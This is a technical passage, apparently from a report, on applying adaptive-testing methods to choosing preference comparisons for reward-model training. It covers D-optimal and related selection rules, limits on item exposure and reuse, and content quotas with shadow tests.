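| Uncertainty sampling | has a predicted outcome closest to 50% | A, C, B, D |
| Maximum reward difference | has the largest predicted score gap | D, B, C, A |
| D-optimality | most increases the determinant of M | D, B, A, C |
| A-optimality | most reduces the sum of the weights' variances | D, B, A, C |
| G-optimality | most reduces the largest prediction variance | D, B, C, A |
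| BALD | has the answer most informative about the weights | D, B, A, C |

### Testing the rules on language model responses

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules. Besides random choice, D-optimal selection, uncertainty sampling, maximum reward difference and a batch version of BALD, they tried:

- a "past-aware" D-optimal rule, which adds the information from earlier rounds to that of the new batch, as the four-candidate example does
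- a rule that maximizes the determinant of the summed x xᵀ and leaves out P(1 − P), so that it ignores the model's predictions
- a coreset rule, which looks for a small set of comparisons that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

The rules were first run on an artificial problem with two features, where their choices could be plotted. Uncertainty sampling paired points with similar rewards. Maximum reward difference paired extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection often compared several points with the same anchor point, and it covered a wide range of feature values while keeping the rewards within each pair fairly similar.

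The main experiment used responses from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3-8B) to prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. A small neural network turned a fixed numerical representation of each prompt and response into a score, and the selection formulas used the features in the network's last layer. In each round, the program drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. It chose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs, obtained their labels and retrained the network.

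Existing "golden" reward models supplied the labels in place of people. The final test used 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each. The researchers measured how well the trained model's ranking of the responses to each prompt agreed with the golden model's, and how high the golden model scored the trained model's top choice. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The two D-optimal rules did best on both measures across the language models and datasets, and their results varied less from run to run. They also did better with smaller batches, which let the program update its estimates more often. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes, so computing time is not a major obstacle to using small batches. A developer would still have to organize the annotators' work around them.

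Shen and colleagues then allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, sampling 20,000 candidates from about 25 million. D-optimal selection again performed best. Cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases, and uncertainty sampling improved the most, probably because two responses to the same prompt with equal scores are often similar, like C in the example, whereas equally good responses to different prompts can have very different features. However, people may find it hard to judge between responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a good apology.

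These results are good evidence that the mathematics works when its assumptions roughly hold, but weaker evidence about human annotation. A golden reward model has a definite score for every response, including responses to unrelated prompts, whereas human annotators can get tired or interpret "helpful" differently from one day to the next. D-optimal selection might lose some of its advantage as a result, and some studies have found no gain from adaptive selection over random choice.

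### Comparisons whose winner is already clear

D-optimal selection is designed to learn the weights, but a developer may only need to know which response in each pair is better. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that this goal requires a different rule. Suppose the model estimates a score difference of 5, give or take 3. The whole interval is above zero, so the winner is already clear even though the interval is wide. An estimate of 0.2, give or take 0.5, is more precise but leaves the winner in doubt. Ordinary D- and G-optimal selection do not account for where an interval lies relative to zero.

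Their criterion has two parts:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated score difference|

The program picks the comparison with the highest value. A positive value means the interval includes zero. The first part of the value is large for comparisons that D- or G-optimal selection would favour, and the second part lowers it for those that uncertainty sampling would avoid.

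The balance between the parts shifts as data accumulate. Take the four candidates again, with a half-width of two standard errors. Then suppose that later judgements multiply the information by 25 and leave β unchanged:

| | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, M = diag(4, 1) | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 3.46 | D, B, A, C |
| Later, M = diag(100, 25) | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −1.34 | A, C, B, D |

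The criterion first matches D-optimal selection and later uncertainty sampling. D-optimal selection would keep the order D, B, A, C throughout, even after the winners of B and D are no longer in doubt.

Zhao and Jun prove that the two-part criterion can save many labels. In their example, each of d comparisons concerns a different weight. The score difference is 1 for every comparison except the last, where it is a small number ε. A method that always picks the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every winner. The two-part criterion drops the easy comparisons early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

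They also tested the criterion on the human judgements in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They froze the language model, trained only a linear layer on top of it, and chose 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, the two-part criterion predicted held-out judgements more accurately than five other methods, including random choice. D-optimal selection did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

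Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to their D-optimal method not using the labels. But their printed formula includes the term P(1 − P), which is calculated from the current estimate and therefore depends on the labels. The theory would predict the stall in either case, because even a D-optimal method that used the labels this way would keep refining score differences after the winner was clear. The stall doesn't contradict the results of Shen and colleagues, who measured success differently and used a network whose features changed as it learned.

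The gains were less certain when the reward models picked the best of eight new responses. Two larger reward models evaluated the picks, and on average both rated the two-part criterion above all five alternatives. The advantage over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Uncertainty sampling failed badly in a simulation with 100 comparisons and 15 features. Forty of the comparisons were close and differed from one another in only a few directions. The program kept choosing these and learned little about the other directions, so it could not settle many of the easy comparisons with confidence. In the same simulation, a more elaborate algorithm built on the same idea as the two-part criterion settled more comparisons than any other method.

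The example shows one weakness of the criterion. The model predicts an exact tie for A, so the remaining uncertainty for A stays positive no matter how many labels the program collects. Zhao and Jun's theory assumes no exact ties, but near-ties are common in practice, and annotators may have no stable preference in those cases. A developer could cap the number of labels collected for any one kind of comparison, or stop when the likely score difference is too small to matter.

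### Ranking a fixed set of items

Uncertainty sampling looks better when the program ranks a fixed set of essays, as in adaptive comparative judgement. Each essay has its own score, so x always has a 1 for one essay, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Every x has the same length, much as every item in the Rasch model has the same discrimination, so uncertainty sampling does less harm by ignoring x.

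Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested six selection rules for this setting in simulations with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item. One rule picked the pair with the highest entropy, meaning the least predictable outcome, another picked pairs at random, and a third avoided repeating pairs. The other three were new "knowledge gradient" rules, which calculate how each possible answer would change the estimates and pick the pair with the best expected result. They differed in what counted as a good result: a large change in the ranking, less uncertainty about the ranks, or scores that are further apart relative to their uncertainty.

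The researchers had reason to expect looking ahead to help. Suppose a program's results so far clearly place A and B as the two best of five essays but don't show which is better. The program has never compared C with E, so it treats that outcome as equally uncertain, even though results against other essays suggest that C is stronger. An entropy rule might pick C and E, even though comparing A with B would improve the ranking more.

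In the simulations, the simple entropy rule recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. The rule that looks ahead to reduce uncertainty about the ranks did worst of the six at moderate noise. At the highest noise level, where the random variation in each item's performance was two-thirds as large as the spread of true ability, the rule based on separating the scores gave the most accurate ranking. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule wastes comparisons on pairs that look uncertain only because the judgements are noisy. Even at that noise level, the entropy rule estimated how likely each item was to hold each rank better than the score-separation rule did.

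The entropy rule is a reasonable default for ranking a small, fixed set of items when judges are fairly consistent. The simulations had no human judges and no features shared between items, so they don't support using the rule for reward models, where feature differences vary widely.

### Choosing for a purpose

A pass/fail test doesn't need a precise score for its strongest candidates, so the program can choose items that are most informative at the cut score, the lowest ability that passes, instead of at each candidate's own estimate. If the cut score is 0 and someone's estimate is 2, an item with a = 1 and b = 2 provides 0.105 of information at the cut score, while one with a = 1 and b = 0 provides 0.25. Choosing the second item helps the program decide whether this person should pass, though it learns less about their exact ability.

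For preference data, the equivalent of the cut score depends on what the developer will do with the model. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, consider the goal of ordering items. They argue that reducing uncertainty about every weight equally is likely to waste comparisons, because some weights hardly affect the order. Their rule picks the comparison with the highest P(1 − P)√v, which is roughly the standard deviation of the predicted probability. In the four-candidate example, the rule ranks B just ahead of D, at 0.210 to 0.203. D's score difference is much less certain, but its predicted probability is already high enough that most plausible changes in the score difference would move that probability less.

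In a simulation that ordered 200 chest X-rays by age, this rule beat the alternatives over 2,000 comparisons. BALD improved about as quickly at first but then levelled off, probably because it avoided pairs with noisy outcomes. Such pairs can need several judgements before a program can order them correctly.

Bergström and colleagues also tested their rule on three sets of human judgements, about the clarity of images, the negativity of political advertisements and the apparent age of faces. It matched or beat the other rules on all three. But on the last two, models that relied only on features soon stopped improving, because better selection could not make up for information that the features lacked. Adding a separate correction for each item let them keep improving. A reward model can't use such corrections, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it would need better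 features instead.

A rule designed for a specific goal is not always worth the extra computation. Pallone and colleagues compared a rule that reduced entropy with one that directly reduced the chance of mispredicting a person's choices. The two performed about equally well on both measures, and the entropy rule needed much less computation. Their theory assumes that people make mistakes at the same rate whether the options are close or far apart, so it doesn't apply directly to the Bradley-Terry model.

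If a developer will use the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, mistakes about the order of the poor ones do no harm. Zhao and Jun object to judging reward models only by whether they pick the best response. A model can identify the best of three responses and still misorder the other two, and they consider such finer distinctions crucial for training. Their own standard counts every wrongly predicted winner equally, although a mistake about two nearly equal responses does much less harm than preferring a terrible response to a good one.

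The mathematics of training gives a more direct measure of which errors matter. Developers usually reward the language model for high scores and penalize it for drifting from a reference model. Liu and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best balance, where the policy is the set of probabilities with which the model writes each response:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ)

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of writing response y, r(y) is its score, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 2 points above all the others. With τ = 0.25, the trained model would write it about 75% of the time. If the reward model scored it 2 points below the others, the trained model would almost never write it, so its behaviour would barely differ from the reference model's.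 Overrating a rare response can therefore do far more damage than underrating it by the same amount.

A developer can take this into account by applying a criterion like G-optimality only to the predictions that affect training. Suppose the trained model's likely responses differ only in the first feature. The relevant variance is then A's, which is 0.25. Judging A lowers it to 0.235, and judging C lowers it very slightly. Judging B or D, the two best choices under D-optimality, leaves it unchanged.

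A developer doesn't know which responses the trained model will tend to produce until after training. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it. One practical approach is to train the language model for a while, sample new responses from it, have annotators compare those that the reward model scores highest with ordinary ones, and then repeat. These comparisons are likely to reveal responses that the reward model has overrated. The developer can still choose part of each batch by D-optimality, so that the reward model also learns about responses the language model doesn't yet produce.

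## Limiting how often the same prompts and responses are used

An adaptive test that always picks the most informative item gives a few items to a large share of test takers and leaves many items unused. Testing programmes limit this mainly because people memorize questions and pass them on. Developers who collect comparisons have little to keep secret, but overusing the same prompts and responses can still damage a reward model.

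### Why a few items get most of the use

An item's exposure rate is the share of tests in which it appears. The rates of all the items add up to the test length, so the average rate is the test length divided by the size of the pool. With 20 items per test and a pool of 400, the average rate is 5%.

Selecting for maximum information pushes the rates far from this average. Everyone starts with the same ability estimate, so everyone gets the same first item. *Enhancing High‐Resolution Assessment in Pain Disorders* reports simulations of an adaptive pain questionnaire in which every initial session began with the same two items in the same order, followed by one of two others.

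The estimates then diverge, but the program keeps choosing items with high discrimination, a, because information depends on a². If two items have the same difficulty, the one with a = 2 provides more information than the one with a = 0.5 for anyone within about 2.2 units of that difficulty. Further away, neither provides much. In a pool with a full range of difficulties, there is always a better item nearby, so the program never chooses the weak one.

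Han simulated 2,000 people who each took a 20-item test from a pool of 400. When items were selected for maximum information with no exposure control, more than half the pool went unused, so fewer than 200 items supplied all 40,000 questions. Difficulty matching and a-stratification, which saves highly discriminating items for later in the test, kept every item to at most 20% of tests without further control.

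Items are also used less evenly as more of the selection becomes adaptive. *A multidimensional Elo method for online item calibration* reports a simulation with 180 items, each expected to appear about 200 times. Under random selection, the standard deviation of the number of times items appeared was about 4% of the average, and no item was underexposed. When selection was fully adaptive and each item measured one trait, the standard deviation rose to 40–44% of the average, and 12–16% of the items were underexposed.

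Real pairwise tests have the same problem. Oswald (2010), in *Practical Recommendations for Trait-level Estimation in NCAPS*, analysed an adaptive personality test that 8,956 US Navy sailors had taken. Most statements accounted for 1% or less of the showings for their trait, but some reached 4%. That is a lot, because each sailor saw only 12 pairs, or 24 statements, per trait. A statement that every sailor saw once would account for 1/24 of the showings, or 4.2%, so the most common statements probably reached almost everyone. Oswald points out that the program has no answers to use when it chooses the first pair for a trait, so the rule should produce the same pair for every sailor.

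### Memorized questions in the GRE

In 1994, the test preparation company Kaplan sent employees to take the new computerized GRE, an American graduate school admission test, and asked them to remember what they could. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that 20 people, each taking the test once, had collected 70% to 80% of its questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, briefly suspended the computerized test and promised to show each question to a smaller proportion of students. It also sued Kaplan, which agreed to pay $150,000 and not to memorize ETS questions again, according to Viadero (1998).

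*ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that monitors standardized testing, reports that the president of ETS named the high overlap among the tests Kaplan's people took as a major concern in a deposition. This overlap is determined by each item's exposure rate, the share of test takers who see it. If an item's rate is p, two randomly chosen test takers both see it with probability p², so the expected number of shared items is the sum of p² over the pool. In a 20-item test, two people share one item on average if all 400 items in the pool have a rate of 5%, but ten if the program uses only 40 of the items, at 50% each.

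Leaks later appeared to affect real scores. In 2002, ETS found GRE questions on Chinese and Korean websites. As CBS News reported in *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, ETS compared scores across 40 countries and territories and found that they had risen significantly only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. It suspended the computerized test in those four places.

### Four ways to spread the use

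The simplest control, called the randomesque method, picks at random from the few most informative items. With a group of five, each item opens 20% of tests, instead of one item opening them all. But the method doesn't cap how often an item is used over a whole test, since an item that stays in the top five for ten questions in a row has an 89% chance of appearing.

The Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), the US military's pairwise test, uses a threshold instead of a fixed group size. Drasgow and colleagues explain that its program picks at random among the pairs that provide at least 70% of the maximum available information. If too few pairs qualify, the program lowers the threshold in steps.

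The Sympson-Hetter method does aim for a definite cap. It separates selecting an item, because it is the best one available, from administering it:

P(administered) = P(selected) × P(administered if selected)

Suppose the cap is 20% of tests, and the program selects item A in 50% of simulated tests. The program then sets A's exposure parameter, the probability that a test taker gets A once it is selected, to 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. In a live test, each time the program selects A, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.40 or less, the test taker gets A. Otherwise the program sets A aside for the rest of that test and considers the next best item, which has its own exposure parameter. A therefore appears in 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of tests.

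But the program now turns A down in 30% of tests and has to use another item instead. Suppose item B is next in line in all of those tests, and the program had previously selected B in only another 15%. B's selection rate rises to 45%. B then needs a parameter of 0.44 to stay under the cap, so the program turns B down in 25% of tests and selects item C more often. The testing programme has to repeat the simulation and adjust the parameters for the whole pool until no item exceeds the cap.

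Any later change to the pool can upset this balance. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, cite a study of a related method in which deleting one item made the other items' parameters unsuitable. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* warns that changing a couple of items can completely alter exposure rates, especially under Sympson-Hetter.

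An item can also stay under an overall cap while being used heavily within one ability group. If everyone in the top 10% gets the same hard item, its overall exposure rate may be only 10%, but strong candidates who discuss the test will all know the item. Conditional methods address this by giving each item a separate exposure parameter for each ability group. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Lewis, 1995) proposed a variant of Sympson-Hetter and also extended it to use separate parameters for each group.

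The fade-away method uses live counts of how often each item has appeared. The program multiplies each item's information by C/U, where C is the usage limit and U is the number of times the item has appeared so far. With C = 200, an item with information 0.80 and 400 uses scores 0.40, while one with information 0.50 and 100 uses scores 1.00, so the program picks the second. If C is the same for every item, it doesn't affect the order, so the weighting discourages overuse without enforcing a cap. The method needs a central server that collects counts from all the test centres, and Han notes that such a network makes it unnecessary to predict exposure by simulation.

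### The cost in precision

In Han's simulation, selecting items by maximum information, with no exposure control, gave the smallest standard errors. Choosing randomly among the best items raised the errors slightly but lowered the highest exposure rates only slightly. The Sympson-Hetter method kept every item's exposure rate at or below 20%. The conditional method, which applied a 20% cap within each of six ability groups, used items in a similar pattern, but standard errors rose sharply for abilities below −1.5 and above 1.5.

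The conditional method loses precision at the extremes because few items suit the people there. With a 20% cap and a 20-item test, each group needs at least 100 suitable items. If only 30 are hard enough for the strongest group, each test can include an average of only 6 of them, and the other 14 items have to be easier. If those 14 are two units too easy and every item has a = 1, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.58.

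When items were selected for maximum information, fade-away weighting greatly reduced the highest exposure rates but did not necessarily bring neglected items into use. It worked best with Han's own selection criterion, which favours less discriminating items early in the test. That combination used the pool most evenly and still had consistently low standard errors. Otherwise, stricter exposure control generally meant less precision.

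Other studies broadly agree that moderate exposure control reduces precision only slightly. *Investigating Item Exposure Control Methods in Computerized Adaptive Testing* found no great differences in precision between random choice, Sympson-Hetter, fade-away and no control at all. Fade-away was generally best at evening out item use and reducing overlap. In the research that Georgiadou and colleagues review, random choice from six items performed well, while random choice from three did too little to limit exposure. A simulation with reading passages found similar precision under several controls, but Sympson-Hetter made poor use of the pool because it stops the program from overusing the best items but has no mechanism for increasing use of the worst.

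### Which reasons apply to comparisons

Preference comparisons mostly don't need to be kept secret, because they have no answer key and an annotator normally gains nothing by seeing one in advance. Han lists personality measures among the tests that don't need exposure control, apparently for a similar reason. But TAPAS, a personality test given to military applicants, controls exposure partly for security, because applicants have a motive to look good. The need for secrecy depends more on what people stand to gain than on whether a question has a right answer. Developers do need to protect check questions, which have known answers and are used to catch careless annotators.

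A better reason to limit reuse is that one response's peculiarities can affect every comparison it appears in. Suppose a developer wants to know how much annotators value politeness and collects 50 comparisons between a polite response and a blunt one. Each response also has quirks that the model's features miss, such as a good joke or a small factual error, and these shift its appeal by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The quirks add the following error to the average score difference:

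| Polite responses used | Comparisons per polite response | Typical error from quirks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.50 |

In all three cases, the blunt responses differ from one another. When there is only one polite response, the estimated effect of politeness includes that response's quirks, and collecting more judgements about it doesn't help. If the polite responses all have the same features, the Fisher information is identical in the three cases, so the reported standard error doesn't reveal the problem. D-optimal selection can easily cause this problem. In Shen and colleagues' artificial example, it often compared several points with the same anchor.

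Ranking a fixed set of items requires some reuse, because each item has its own score and the comparisons have to link all the items. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design*, the specification for a program that ranks up to 2,000 items, uses 30% of the early comparisons to link items to a changing set of 10 to 40 anchors. A reward model needs anchors less because it already links responses through their shared features.

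A few prompts can dominate a batch in a similar way. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, so 12 prompts are enough to fill a batch of 500 comparisons. Many of those pairs are also redundant, because once the model has the score differences between one response and the other nine, it can work out the remaining 36 by subtraction. Further judgements can reduce noise, but the developer learns nothing from them about how annotators would respond to other prompts. Quotas for categories of prompt don't solve this, because a single coding prompt could fill the whole coding quota.

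Uneven sampling also matters on public platforms that rank language models by users' votes. Suppose a platform collects 100,000 votes, and one model appears in 20% of the comparisons while another appears in 0.5%. If the contests are close and the opponents' scores are well established, the standard errors of the two models' scores are about 0.014 and 0.089. Shifting 1,000 comparisons from the first model to the second would cut the second's standard error to about 0.052 and raise the first's only to about 0.015.

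### When the same person sees a repeat

An annotator who remembers choosing a response may choose it again just to be consistent. Training the reward model on both choices would then treat the second as new evidence, although it mostly reflects the first.

Adaptive personality tests limit how often each person sees a statement. Drasgow and colleagues explain that, without a limit, the TAPAS program would soon reuse highly discriminating statements, because they are informative whichever statement they are paired with. In the 2019 version, a statement can appear in at most two pairs per person, with at least 75 other pairs in between. Drasgow and colleagues give memory as one reason for this gap.

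Lin, Brown and Williams (2022), in *Multidimensional Forced-Choice CAT With Dominance Items*, set a stricter limit by building each pair only from adjectives the person had not yet seen. With 120 pairs and a bank of 279 adjectives, only 41 were left for the last pair, so the program had the fewest to choose from when its estimate of the person's traits was best.

Simulations suggest that such limits need not reduce efficiency or accuracy much. Qiu, de la Torre and colleagues (2022), in *Computerized adaptive testing for ipsative tests with multidimensional pairwise-comparison items*, controlled how often each simulated person saw a statement without losing efficiency. *Computerized adaptive testing for forced choice ipsative items* also reports comparable accuracy. Simulated people don't remember earlier questions unless the researcher programs them to, so these studies measure what is lost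 by setting a limit but not its benefit.

Limiting reuse can reduce precision a lot when the pool is small. In the pain questionnaire simulations, the program avoided repeating items when possible over three sessions. The adaptive version was more precise than the fixed short forms in the first two sessions but less precise in the third, because the program had already used the best items. A developer can avoid this by generating more responses.

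Some repeats are worth planning. Giving the same pair to several annotators shows how much they disagree, and giving it to the same annotator twice, a few days apart, shows how consistent that person is. The second showing should reverse the order of the responses, as *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design* requires, so that a habit of picking the first response doesn't look like consistency.

### Setting limits for a batch

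A developer can use one program to count how often each prompt and response has been used, and to stop choosing any that reaches its cap. The developer therefore doesn't need Sympson-Hetter, which suits test centres that can't share counts during testing. That method also works best with a stable pool, and a developer's pool changes with every batch.

Caps are easier to set as a multiple of average use than as a fixed percentage, because a fixed percentage becomes looser as the number of items grows. *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design* bars an item that has appeared in more than about 8% of recent comparisons. With 30 items, the program counts the last 200 comparisons, so the cap is 16 appearances, close to the average of 13. With 500 items, it counts the last 250, so the cap is 20 appearances, far above the average of one.

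For a batch of 500 comparisons from 500 prompts with ten responses each, a developer could start with these limits:

| Count | Average in the batch | Starting cap |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per prompt | 1 | 5 |
| Appearances per response | 0.2 | 3 |
| Judgements per pair | 0.02 | 1, plus planned repeats |
| Times one annotator sees a response | Depends on the number of annotators | 2, well spaced |

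The last cap is adapted from TAPAS, and the others are rough judgements that the developer should adjust. The program should keep running totals across batches, because a response that appears three times in every batch will eventually dominate the data. It should not give all of a prompt's comparisons to one annotator, since that person's taste would be hard to separate from the effect of the prompt.

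To find out what a cap costs, the developer can select the batch with and without it and compare the determinants of the total information matrix M, including earlier comparisons:

relative information = (det M with cap / det M without cap)^(1/d)

Here d is the number of weights. If the result is 0.99, the cap loses about as much information as discarding 1% of all the comparisons so far. The developer can tighten the caps until the loss becomes noticeable. This calculation leaves out the benefit of averaging over more quirks, so a small loss is usually worth accepting.

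Signs of overuse include a large gap between the highest count and the median, and a rising share of candidates that the program rejects because of the caps, which means that the selection rule keeps choosing the same material. Another sign is that annotators answer much faster when a response comes up again. The developer can also calculate an effective number of responses by squaring each response's share of all appearances, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. For example, if 500 comparisons contain 901 different responses, one of which appears 100 times while the rest appear once each, the effective number is only about 92.

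The most direct check is to retrain the reward model without the most frequently used response or prompt. If its predictions for other prompts change much more than they do after removing the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, the model depends too heavily on that response or prompt. The developer should then use the next part of the budget on different responses with similar features.

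## Keeping the mix of topics and annotators representative

A batch of comparisons can stay within every cap on reuse and still consist almost entirely of coding questions. Testing programmes prevent this kind of imbalance with content constraints, which fix how many items must come from each category. Developers can use the same methods to enforce their own constraints, but they first have to decide what the mix should be, which a testing programme usually does before anyone writes an item.

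### Why tests fix their content

Leung, Chang and Hau (2003), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, imagine a 28-item mathematics test in which one student gets only arithmetic items and another only geometry. Both scores could have small standard errors, but comparing them would make little sense because they would measure different things. The standard errors don't reveal this problem because they are calculated from a model that assumes every item measures the same ability.

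Adaptive item selection can unintentionally produce lopsided tests. Stocking and Swanson, in *A Method for Severely Constrained Item Selection in Adaptive Testing*, simulated a 27-item verbal test that was supposed to have six analogies and five sentence completions. When they removed nearly all the constraints, the average test had 0.9 analogies and 9.5 sentence completions. Its reliability rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and the constrained test would have to be about 55% longer to match that, but the unconstrained test measured a different mixture of skills. Wang and Zhang (2015), in *Effects of Item Bank Design and Item Selection Methods on Content Balance*, call this trade-off between efficiency and validity inevitable.

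### From a fixed script to weighted deviations

The simplest method is a script that lists the category for each position in the test, such as algebra, geometry, algebra, arithmetic, geometry. At each position, the program picks the most informative item from that category. Han points out that a script only suits one test length, since someone who finishes early gets only the first part of the mix. Each item must also belong to a single category. If the test has three subjects and two types of problem, the script needs six categories, and classifying items in more ways soon leaves too few in each category.

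Constrained CAT compares each category's share of the items given so far with its target share, then picks the next item from the category furthest below its target. This works for tests of any length, but the program has to use that category even when another has a much better item. It also makes the order of topics predictable. Modified constrained CAT lets the program choose from any category whose quota isn't full. A third method, the modified multinomial model, draws the category at random according to the target shares and adjusts the odds as quotas fill up.

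Leung and colleagues compared these three methods in simulations with 700 mathematics items from four areas. They gave 5,000 simulated people tests of 16, 28 and 40 items, with a target maximum exposure rate of 10% or 20%. For the 28-item test with the 10% target, the results were:

| Method | Correlation with true ability | Items over the exposure target | Items in fewer than 2% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
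| Constrained CAT | 0.971 | 119 | 393 |
| Modified constrained CAT | 0.970 | 109 | 386 |
| Modified multinomial model | 0.970 | 108 | 380 |

Precision was almost the same in every condition. The multinomial model overexposed the fewest items in five of the six conditions.

The choice of method can matter more when topics differ in difficulty. In *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints*, Bengs, Brefeld and Kröhne (2018) simulated 30-item tests with upper limits on three content categories. When difficulty was unrelated to category, constrained CAT wasted two or three items compared with the best possible method. When some categories were harder than others, it wasted eight or nine at the worst-affected ability levels, because it kept selecting from categories that had no suitable items for the person. Comparisons probably resemble the second case, since a reward model will be much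 less certain about some topics than others. A developer should therefore let the program fill quotas in any order.

Stocking and Swanson's weighted deviations method turns the rules into penalties. For each candidate item, the program calculates how far the test would be from each target, multiplies each gap by a weight and adds the results. Low information counts as one more gap. The program then picks the item with the smallest total. This method can handle many overlapping rules (the verbal test had 41) and always produces a test, but the test can break some of the rules. For example, one rule allowed one or two antonym items about human relations. About 65% of simulated test takers got a number outside that range, and many of the stronger ones got three or four, apparently because those items suited their level.

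### The shadow test

Choosing one item at a time is risky when the rules overlap, because a program can't take back an item that someone has already answered. Suppose a two-item test needs one arithmetic and one algebra item, and also one pure and one applied item. The pool contains:

- a pure arithmetic item with information 0.25
- a pure algebra item with information 0.22
- an applied arithmetic item with information 0.20.

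A program that picks the best permitted item starts with pure arithmetic. It then needs an applied algebra item, and there isn't one.

Van der Linden and Reese, in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, avoid such dead ends by having the program assemble a complete test before every item. Let sᵢ be 1 if that test includes item i and 0 if it doesn't. The program solves:

maximize Σ Iᵢ(θ̂) sᵢ

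subject to

- Σ sᵢ = n, the length of the test
- L_c ≤ Σ sᵢ ≤ U_c, adding over the items in category c, for every category
- sᵢ = 1 for every item the person has already answered
- sᵢ = 0 or 1 for every other item.

Here Iᵢ(θ̂) is the item's information at the current ability estimate, and L_c and U_c are the minimum and maximum number of items allowed from category c. The solution is called a shadow test because the test taker never sees all of it. The program gives only the shadow test's most informative unanswered item, updates the ability estimate and solves the problem again. In the example, the only valid test combines pure algebra with applied arithmetic, so the program starts with pure algebra. It can always complete a valid test by giving the remaining items from the previous shadow test.

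The drawback of shadow tests is the computation they can require, because an item can count towards several quotas at once and the number of possible tests grows exponentially with the pool. In practice, good software is easily fast enough. In simulations by Bengs and colleagues, shadow tests took less than 30 milliseconds per item on average. They also proved that with a single set of quotas, such as one maximum for each subject, a shadow test is unnecessary because modified constrained CAT picks exactly the same items. Two overlapping sets require planning ahead but can still be handled efficiently. For three or more, no known fast method always finds the best test.

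Van der Linden (2005), in *Capitalization on item calibration error in computer adaptive testing*, compared shadow tests with weighted deviations on an adaptive version of the American law school admission test. Weighted deviations broke some of the constraints and estimated ability less accurately than shadow tests. But Han notes that when no shadow test can meet every constraint, it can be hard to work out which constraint is causing the problem.

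### Quotas for an annotation batch

A developer can write the same problem for comparisons. Let sᵢₖ be 1 if comparison i goes to an annotator from group k. Then:

maximize log det(M + Σ sᵢₖ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) xᵢ xᵢᵀ)

subject to

- Σ sᵢₖ = n, the size of the batch
- a minimum and maximum number of comparisons for each topic, language and safety category
- a minimum and maximum number for each annotator group
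- at most one annotator per comparison, apart from planned repeats.

Suppose a batch has room for three comparisons and there is only one unknown to estimate, so the information from each comparison is a single number. Topic A has comparisons with information 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and topic B has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. With no quota, the program takes all three from A, for a total of 2.4. If it must take one from B, it replaces the 0.7 with the 0.5, and the total falls to 2.2, a loss of about 8%. Requiring a second comparison from B replaces the 0.8 with the 0.4, which loses twice as much information as the first swap.

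Simple sums like these work only for a single parameter. Suppose instead that A's comparisons inform one weight and B's inform another, and that earlier judgements have provided 1 unit of information about each. The determinant is then the product of the two totals:

| Comparisons from B | Sum of information | Loss | Determinant with two weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | none | 3.40 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 8% | 4.05 |
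| 2 | 1.8 | 25% | 3.61 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 54% | 2.10 |

With two weights, D-optimal selection takes one comparison from B without any quota, so the quota costs nothing.

The determinant makes the problem harder to solve because the standard software for shadow tests is designed to work with a sum. *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* keeps the sum for tests of several abilities by using Kullback-Leibler information instead. A developer can also add comparisons one at a time, each time choosing the one the quotas still allow that most increases the determinant. If several quotas overlap, this can leave no allowed comparison before the batch is full, but the program can still swap earlier choices because the batch hasn't been sent to annotators yet.

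Setting one quota for topics and another for annotators can still leave a lopsided batch. If older annotators judge all the medical comparisons and younger ones all the coding, every quota can be full, yet the reward model can't separate the effect of age from the effect of topic. Setting a quota for every combination isn't practical, because ten topics, five languages, four safety categories and seven annotator groups make 1,400 combinations, more than the number of comparisons in many batches. It is easier to choose the comparisons first and then assign them at random to annotators qualified to judge them.

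### What a program neglects without quotas

D-optimal selection already favours variety, but only variety that the reward model's features can represent. The information in a comparison is P(1 − P) x xᵀ, where P is the predicted probability that one response is preferred and x is the difference between the two responses' features. A topic can therefore wrongly appear uninformative if the model's predictions are too close to 0 or 1, or if its features miss the differences between responses.

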